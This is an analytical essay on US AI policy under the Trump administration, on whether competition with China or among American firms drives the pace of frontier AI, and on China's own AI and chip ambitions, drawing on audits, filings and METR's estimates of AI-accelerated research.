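Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model, so revoking it reduced paperwork more than it sped up development. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), the United States had little red tape to remove compared with Europe, and even with China in some areas.

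By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed 7 of the recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Another 9 were in progress, and the Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. An agency could often complete a recommendation by publishing guidance or starting a programme, so these numbers measure administrative work rather than whether AI development sped up.

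The administration thinks slow adoption, especially in large organisations, is a bigger obstacle than a lack of good models, and adoption is the area where it has achieved the most. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, negotiated access to commercial AI systems for federal agencies. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A federal programme that shares compute with academics has supported more than 600 research teams.

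These measures make AI easier to get, but we can't tell from them how much people use it or whether it improves their work. Congress's auditors found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### Faster permits and more power

In an executive order the same month, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Trump told agencies to exempt more data-centre projects from detailed environmental review, offer federal land and consider loans or grants. A project qualifies if, for example, it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, enough for roughly 58,000 H100 chips. Agencies can also put projects on FAST-41, a 2015 programme that sets a public timetable for every federal permit.

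The first data centre, an expansion of an existing site in Virginia, joined FAST-41 in April 2026. The Permitting Council (2026), which runs the programme, reported that the developer expects construction to begin by January 2028, two and a half years after Trump's order. The council's director said that handling the permits for a data centre, its power plant and its transmission line in parallel cuts the time per project by 25%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. The Wilson Center found no measurable reduction in permitting times that it could attribute to the Action Plan.

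Even a real saving of 25% might not open a data centre sooner. If a developer can arrange permits, power and equipment at the same time, the wait is roughly

wait = max(permits, power connection, equipment)

If permits take 24 months, a power connection takes 36 and equipment takes 12, cutting the permit time to 18 months would not finish the project any sooner, because the developer would still wait 36 months for power. If power took only 12 months, the same cut would save six months.

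Electricity is also where the administration compares itself most directly with China. Trump promised in July 2025 that the United States would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. This was unrealistic, since China had added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, mostly wind and solar and several times the American figure. Meanwhile, the administration required the interior secretary to give wind and solar projects on federal land an extra review, according to Latitude Media.

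The government has since offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, and federal regulators have ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. The Wilson Center found no data centres completed or megawatts delivered as a result of the plan. Some of this work would have happened without the plan. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, which Trump's order replaced, and the Department of Energy identified 16 possible federal sites that April.

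### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. According to the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reported that the aim is to double American scientific productivity within a decade. Economists have no agreed way to measure scientific productivity, but doubling it in a decade would take growth of about 7% a year.

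The Department of Energy has unveiled the Genesis Mission's platform and chosen 297 projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other support. Even if all of this were new money for a single year, it would equal less than 3% of private investment in American AI companies in 2025.

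Congress has been less enthusiastic. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told FedScoop that it is "limited by funding". He disputes reports that the department is taking money from other research to pay for it. If those reports are right, Genesis could speed up some fields of science while slowing others.

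Genesis is mostly a way to get scientists to use AI sooner. It could eventually also advance the AI frontier, for example through better chips or materials, but the number of funded projects doesn't show whether it has done either.

### Can the federal government override state AI laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so worry about China was not enough to make Congress stop states from regulating AI.

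In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering a review to identify state AI laws that the federal government might challenge and tying federal grants to the results. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states in charge of matters such as child protection and zoning.

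An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Wilson Center's audit mentions no state law that the task force had overturned by August. The threat of a lawsuit or lost grants may still discourage legislators from passing AI laws. But many state AI laws would do little to slow frontier developers even if they survived. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Overriding state laws could matter more for adoption, because a company that uses AI in hiring or health care may have to follow different rules in every state.

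### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force takes its name from "super intelligence", Trump's term for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that this is now the government's official term. The group is to coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026).

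The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also reportedly consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches. The report is due in early 2027, so the task force cannot yet have had much effect on the pace of AI. Democrats in Congress objected that the task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

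### China as an argument against regulation

Most of the official texts speak of a race without naming the competitor.

| Measure | How the text describes the contest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Names China's power grid, AI models and influence in international bodies | *America's AI Action Plan* |
| Data-centre permits | Wants to put America "further into the lead"; does not name China | White House |
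| Genesis Mission | "a race for global technology dominance"; does not name China | White House |
| Super Intelligence Force | Wants America to continue "to lead the World" | Associated Press |

Officials are more direct when they defend these policies. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", and the administration argued that excessive regulation could make the United States less competitive with China, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

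David Sacks made this argument most fully after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Sacks, an AI investor, had stepped down as Trump's chief AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him calling the model's results "concerning" and accusing America of "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and plans for the government to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

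Kimi K3 is poor evidence that regulation hurt American developers. The United States had no law requiring approval before release, and K3 was still far behind American models in mathematics and hacking. *An open letter to David Sacks*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, accepted that China was catching up but denied that American regulation was the reason. Sacks's warning about future rules is better supported, because K3 showed that a Chinese developer was close enough to benefit from an American delay.

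### The case for light regulation

In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On that estimate, a three-month approval process would use up a third to half of the lead. American rules also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so a delay could set the United States back without preventing the danger. Heavy rules may also protect the firms that are already ahead, because large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than start-ups can.

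This reasoning is stronger against rules that stop developers from training models or building data centres than against rules that delay a release for testing. Suppose American models are seven months ahead and each new one must wait two months for testing. Customers would then see a five-month lead. It would stay at five months with the next model, because the developer could train that one while the government tested the first. The developer could also use the unreleased model for its own research. It would still lose revenue and user feedback during the delay, but much less than if it couldn't train or build.

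Light regulation would be most valuable if a few months' lead could become permanent, as believers in the dominance doctrine expect. But the United States would then also be rushing to build the systems that are hardest to control.

### Mutually assured deregulation

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks that removing safeguards to win the race defeats its own purpose. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the practice the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it:

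- Moving faster produces a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows innovation substantially.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri replies that other countries soon match each advance, that good rules often help innovation, and that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. As a result, each country's attempt to get ahead makes all of them less safe. For example, if American and Chinese developers each cut two months of testing, the American lead stays the same, but both countries' models are less thoroughly tested.

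Sacks concludes from the short lead that the country must avoid any delay, while Abiri concludes that a few months' advantage doesn't justify a lasting loss of safety. Their disagreement depends mainly on what a country could do with those months.

Abiri cites a gap that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months as evidence that leads don't last. Such percentages are a poor measure, but estimates of the lead in months also suggest that it is short. The claim that regulation helps innovation is weaker because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. Those rules can lead to new products, such as cleaner cars, whereas safety-testing a chatbot may not.

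The administration's own Action Plan, however, supports Abiri on adoption. It lists distrust of AI and a lack of clear standards for managing risk among the reasons sectors such as health care are slow to adopt the technology. Good rules could therefore speed up adoption even if they slightly delayed new models.

It is less certain that the deregulation is mutual. China already has some AI rules that the United States lacks, so it has not simply copied American deregulation.

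### Restrictions that come from the same fear

Fear of China has also led the government to restrict the movement of people, money and knowledge across borders. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Congress strengthened the screening of foreign investment in 2018, and since January 2025 Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese AI and chips and required investors to report others. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and academics' undisclosed ties to China.

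The best evidence that such measures slow research comes from medicine. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 100,000 American scientists before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The difference was clearest when the study took the impact of publications into account.

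The effect on AI is harder to measure. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply, which is consistent with visa rules doing harm, and TNW reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy after Kimi K3's release. But other policies also discourage foreigners, such as the $100,000 fee for new H-1B work visas, which Trump justified as necessary to protect American jobs. Investment screening probably matters less for American developers, because they have raised enormous sums without Chinese money.

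In June 2026 the government restricted American models as well. Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that it asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. The order to Anthropic was a temporary export control on access by non-Americans. It followed warnings that users could get around the models' safeguards. The immediate reason was therefore fear of hacking, and China was at most one of the possible hackers.

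The same month, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. He had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Klare (2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*) sees this order and a national security directive a few days later as a turn toward caution. Sacks objected that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy of winning through innovation.

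The policy response to Kimi K3 was also split. Sacks used the model to argue for fewer rules, while the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). A ban could slow adoption by denying American companies cheap models.

### Opposition at home

Many Americans do not share the administration's enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% of people in China. Resistance to data centres crosses party lines. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called for more limits on building them in December 2025, and by July Sacks was complaining about outright bans.

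The federal government can't easily overcome local opposition, because the national standard it proposed in March would leave zoning to the states. A town could still refuse a data centre that had all its federal permits. The administration has tried to make projects more acceptable by getting large technology companies to pay for their own power and grid upgrades (Data Center Frontier, *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*, 2026). That may calm fears about electricity bills, but it won't satisfy people who object to the noise, the water use or AI itself.

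Members of Congress have also introduced bills to ban or pause advanced AI. None had become law by early December 2026, and the administration opposes strong regulation. For now, Congress limits the policy more by withholding money from Genesis and declining to override the states than through these bills.

### Which measures have changed the pace of AI?

The clearest effect on timing was a temporary delay in adoption. The government's request in June led OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and its order to Anthropic interrupted access to models that people were already using. Neither action is known to have slowed the training of the next models.

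Federal purchasing and the Pentagon's agreements have probably sped up adoption inside the government, though nobody has published figures on how much. The shared compute programme has helped academics who could not otherwise afford compute. Faster permits, the grid programmes and Genesis may affect the pace of AI once they produce working data centres, extra electricity or scientific results. The campaign against state laws has had no proven effect on the pace so far.

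The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, a rough measure of the frontier as a whole, rose at the same pace from July 2025 to June 2026 as it had before, so the Action Plan probably did not quickly speed up frontier development. Amodei attributes the acceleration since that summer mainly to recursive self-improvement.

Fear of losing to China may have had its largest effect by helping to prevent new rules. A law like the one Anthropic proposed could have delayed or blocked some releases, and one of the main arguments against it is that China would catch up. But industry lobbying and a general dislike of regulation also worked against it, so nobody can say whether Congress would have passed such a law without a Chinese competitor.

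## Is it China or domestic competition that makes American AI companies move fast?

American AI companies seem to move fast mainly because they compete with one another. Frontier capability began to grow faster in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind than at any other time since 2023. OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and compute. Competition from China has changed some American companies' decisions, most clearly OpenAI's decision to publish an open-weight model in 2025, but there is little evidence that it has changed the pace of progress at the frontier.

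### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation of the frontier pace | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Progress speeds up after strong Chinese releases or when the American lead shrinks, and companies change their plans because of Chinese competitors |
| Rivalry among American companies | Companies answer each other's releases within weeks, and hurry even when China is far behind |
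| Growing investment | Progress speeds up some time after spending on compute does, at several companies at once |
| AI that helps build AI | Progress speeds up only once AI tools are good enough, and first at the companies with the best ones |

These explanations overlap. Rivalry is a motive, while money and AI tools are ways of acting on it. A company that fears Google might build a bigger data centre and give its researchers AI agents, and all three causes would contribute to its next model. Timing can still rule some causes out, because a Chinese model can't have sped up work that American companies finished before it appeared. But timing can help explain only changes in pace, and a rivalry that had been equally strong for years could keep progress fast without changing its pace.

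### Reasoning models and the speed-up of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI notes that the length of tasks models can complete similarly began to grow 40% faster around October 2024. In April 2024, no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, which was already a year old. This timing makes it less likely that a close Chinese competitor caused American companies to speed up.

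Progress did not speed up again after DeepSeek's R1 either. The best score rose from 132 in May 2024, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to 142 that December, with OpenAI's o1, a rate of about 18 points a year. R1 came out a month after o1. By August 2025 the best score had reached 150, with GPT-5, a rate of about 12 points a year since o1. These rates depend heavily on the choice of dates, because o1 was an unusually big step, but they show no sign that DeepSeek sped up progress.

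The most likely cause of the faster progress in AI is a new way of training, used for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. For all three, the best description was one line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast.

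The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a developer can check answers automatically and reward a model for correct ones. The fourth showed no speed-up. It came from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If companies had been working harder on everything, all four measures should have improved faster. However, the fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

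The timing also differed between companies. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025. A general rise in investment or a shared fear of China should have affected both companies at about the same time. It looks more like one company found a better method and a domestic competitor caught up later.

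The Chinese company DeepSeek may have helped Anthropic and others catch up by publishing a description of how it trained R1 to reason. It would have done so by sharing knowledge rather than by adding competitive pressure, and nobody has shown how much American developers gained.

### Why did pretraining speed up in 2026?

Developers measure pretraining by how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, the model's loss is

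L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

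In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

This change came five months before Kimi K3, so K3 cannot have caused it. R1 came a year earlier and could have caused it, but OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It credits automation to a lesser extent, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

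According to a forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then train larger models quickly because its supply of compute had grown. If the two years are right, the research began in early 2024, before R1. gw offers this account as the simplest explanation, which alternatives would have to improve on, but does not claim to have proved it.

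The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text and changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. But thezvi thinks the speed-up is probably real. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better at prediction.

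The speed-ups of 2024 and 2026 came from different stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns from rewards. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. American companies thus made most of their progress in reinforcement learning for a while and then began to improve pretraining. No new Chinese model set off either change.

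### How much does AI speed up its own development?

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

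Growing investment does not explain this speed-up well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Investment still matters, because Anthropic needs a lot of compute to keep improving at all and to run the AI agents that help its researchers.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the company's progress would suggest. Both figures could be right if other work limits the pace. If a share a of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

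speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/k)

If researchers spend half the time needed for an advance on their own work and the other half waiting for experiments, doing their own work 12 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Employees may also overestimate how much the tools help.

OpenAI's data suggest a similar mix of rapid gains and remaining limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

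METR's explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was just getting the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025, so AI tools explain the later part better than the first.

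### What companies did after DeepSeek R1

The release of R1 on 20 January 2025 caused a panic on the stock market. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if a cheap model could do so well. Chinese competition therefore first made investment in AI look less attractive.

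American companies kept spending anyway, but much of what they announced that winter had little to do with R1.

| Date in 2025 | Announcement | Connection with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year | None, because R1 was not out yet |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle present Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centres | Very unlikely, because such a deal takes months to prepare |
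| 24 January | Meta plans capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year | Unlikely, four days after R1 and before the fall in share prices |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model | Weak, because Sam Altman had promised it within "a couple of weeks" on 17 January |
| 4 and 6 February | Alphabet plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion | Possible, but both were already increasing their spending |
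| 5 August | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019 | Documented, because Altman named Chinese open models as a reason |

Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon plan to spend at least $315 billion in total. Even if R1 had led all four to spend 5% more, the increase would be about $16 billion, roughly a fifth of Microsoft's budget. The announcements do show that the panic didn't make these companies cut back.

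OpenAI charged 63% less per token for o3-mini than for its predecessor, o1-mini, and gave free users access to it. The new price was still about twice what DeepSeek charged for R1. Competition from DeepSeek may have influenced the price, but OpenAI had made large price cuts before, so it is hard to say what it would have charged without that competition.

The best evidence of a faster response is a post Altman wrote on the day of the crash, in which he called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases," without saying which ones. Releasing a finished model a month early would get it to customers sooner, but the frontier pace would change only if the next model also came sooner. A company could use up its stock of finished models this way without training models any faster.

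#### OpenAI's open-weight model

Four days after the crash, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. In August he told CNBC that without an American alternative the world would mostly build on Chinese open-weight models, and that this was an important reason for releasing gpt-oss, though not the only one. Altman has an interest in presenting OpenAI as America's answer to China, but OpenAI gave up some control over its technology with the release, which makes his explanation more credible than a speech alone would be.

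The gpt-oss release did little to raise the frontier pace. The larger version scored 139.6 on Epoch's index, about the same as R1 in January. Two days later OpenAI released its best model, GPT-5, which was closed and scored 150. A Qwen model that Alibaba had published in July scored 145.3, so gpt-oss did not take the open-weight lead from China either. Its main effect was probably on the adoption pace, because American companies that distrusted Chinese models could now run a fairly capable American one on their own computers.

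### What companies did after Kimi K3

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, a month after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model much stronger than R1. If fear of China set the pace, that release should have made American developers hurry. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it improved security and monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI explained that more capable models are riskier to develop and test.

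In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump opposed it. Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

New models kept coming during these months, and commercial reasons explain this at least as well as K3 does, since Anthropic was approaching a share sale and faced strong American competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Nobody outside the company can confirm the original date of the delayed training run. But in its stock-market filing, Anthropic also told investors about a delay of more than a month,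 and a false statement there carries legal risk.

### Who would overtake a company that slowed down?

At the end of 2025, leading American AI developers faced much closer competition from each other than from Chinese companies. Within 24 days, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's scores for them at the time were 154, 150 and 152 respectively, while the best Chinese model scored 145. At the usual rate of improvement of 14 points a year, OpenAI was less than two months behind Google, and the best Chinese model was more than seven months behind.

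If Google had delayed its next model by three months, OpenAI could have overtaken it, but Google would still have been ahead of every Chinese developer. The incentive not to wait therefore came mainly from American competitors. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers also face domestic competition, including from Meituan, a food-delivery company that released its own model in June 2026. Gul thinks Chinese companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign ones.

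Observers abroad can also underestimate how much a small lead over a domestic competitor matters. A bank or hospital that would never send its data to China can quickly switch from OpenAI to Anthropic. American developers also compete directly for the same investors, researchers and chips. However, closed Chinese models and free open-weight ones can take customers who care mostly about price, and this pressure has grown as Chinese models have improved.

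### Shorter tests and earlier releases

The best-documented cases of haste mostly involve American competitors. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees complained that they had felt rushed, while OpenAI denied cutting corners. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google.

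The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to test new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. It attributed this to competitive pressure from Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. Automated tests can save time without making a model less safe, but people are still needed to look for problems nobody has thought of yet.

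In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 earlier than planned, having first scheduled it for later that month. An OpenAI executive said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date. If The Verge was right, the model came out at most a couple of weeks early.

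The clearest case of someone naming a Chinese competitor is Altman's promise after R1, which was about release dates rather than tests. There are too few cases to measure how often each kind of competition matters. They also all involve OpenAI, whose staff have spoken to the press more than most companies' staff. Companies have good reason to hide shortened tests, so there are probably other cases that outsiders don't know about.

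Competition doesn't always prevent a company from delaying a model. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October 2026 that doing so had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to Tech Trenches.

### What company leaders say about their motives

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He wants Anthropic to be a leader because competitors are then more likely to copy its safety practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". But a better model also shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to catch up. Amodei says the opposite danger, that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", is "very real".

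This admission deserves some weight because it is awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as making AI safer. Amodei's claim that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first deserves more caution. It may be sincere, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to keep building. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

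Legal documents are a better guide to what companies fear. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Those competitors include OpenAI and Google as much as any Chinese company. Anthropic's reasons for hiding evidence from METR's readers are similar. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

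### How large is China's part?

METR's estimate can be used to calculate roughly how much causes other than AI have sped up Anthropic. If the company is improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, all other causes together have raised its pace by about 18%. If AI accounts for only half, they have raised it by 45%. Competition with China would be one of those causes, alongside American competition, better methods and more money, so its direct contribution to the recent speed-up is probably small, perhaps a few per cent of the old pace. Fear of China could also have encouraged the company to adopt AI tools sooner.

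China probably contributed almost nothing to the speed-up of 2024. It is much harder to say how much China helps keep the pace high in general. Some investors may support American AI companies partly because they expect the government to protect them from Chinese competition, and the idea of a race with China has helped companies argue against rules that could have slowed them. Neither effect would show up as a sudden change after a Chinese release.

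The new American limits on rented compute may be a better test. If Chinese models fall nine months or more behind in 2027 and American companies keep improving theirs at the same rate, competition from China can't be very important to how fast the frontier advances. If American companies slow down, the result will be harder to interpret, because several of them had already begun slowing down for safety reasons while Chinese models were still close.

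## Is China trying to win the same race?

China's government wants to lead the world in AI, but its plans and spending give little sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. American pressure has pushed China to invest more in its own chips, but nobody has shown that this pressure has made superintelligence a goal of the Chinese state.

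### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Americans have largely invented the race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, made the case in The Wire China in 2025. They make four main claims:

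1. China's leaders want AI mainly for economic development and have not made AGI a national goal.
2. The Chinese state has no large project to build AGI.
3. Chinese officials take the risks of AI seriously and would cooperate with the United States on them.
4. The companies racing to AGI are American, and they use fear of China to win government support and avoid regulation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and consider today's methods promising but probably inadequate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of a state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. When Chinese developers released strong models in 2024, the government responded by promoting the use of AI throughout the economy.

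Their evidence on safety is weaker. In February 2025, leading Chinese researchers, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That summer Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. Chinese officials clearly want a say in international rules, but that is poor evidence that Chinese developers would slow down or test their models more thoroughly.

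The claim about American companies has better support. They seem to hurry mostly because they compete with one another, and Transformer documents how often they mention China when they want something from the government. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times to argue for policies ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. These claims could still be true even if the companies profit from them, and some of the officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls seem to have sincerely believed that AGI was near.

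Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling it "plausible" that AI could one day give a country lasting dominance. He disagrees with believers in the dominance doctrine mainly about what China is doing.

### What the Chinese government wants

In its five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," according to Transformer. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so it may not refer to what Americans call AGI. The AI Plus programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

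Chinese officials use much stronger language about chips. Chan (2026), the Brookings researcher, told Congress that the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls. He compared China's chip programme, not its work on AI models, to the Manhattan Project. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia supplied at least 90% before 2023. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, although a commercial version is probably years away.

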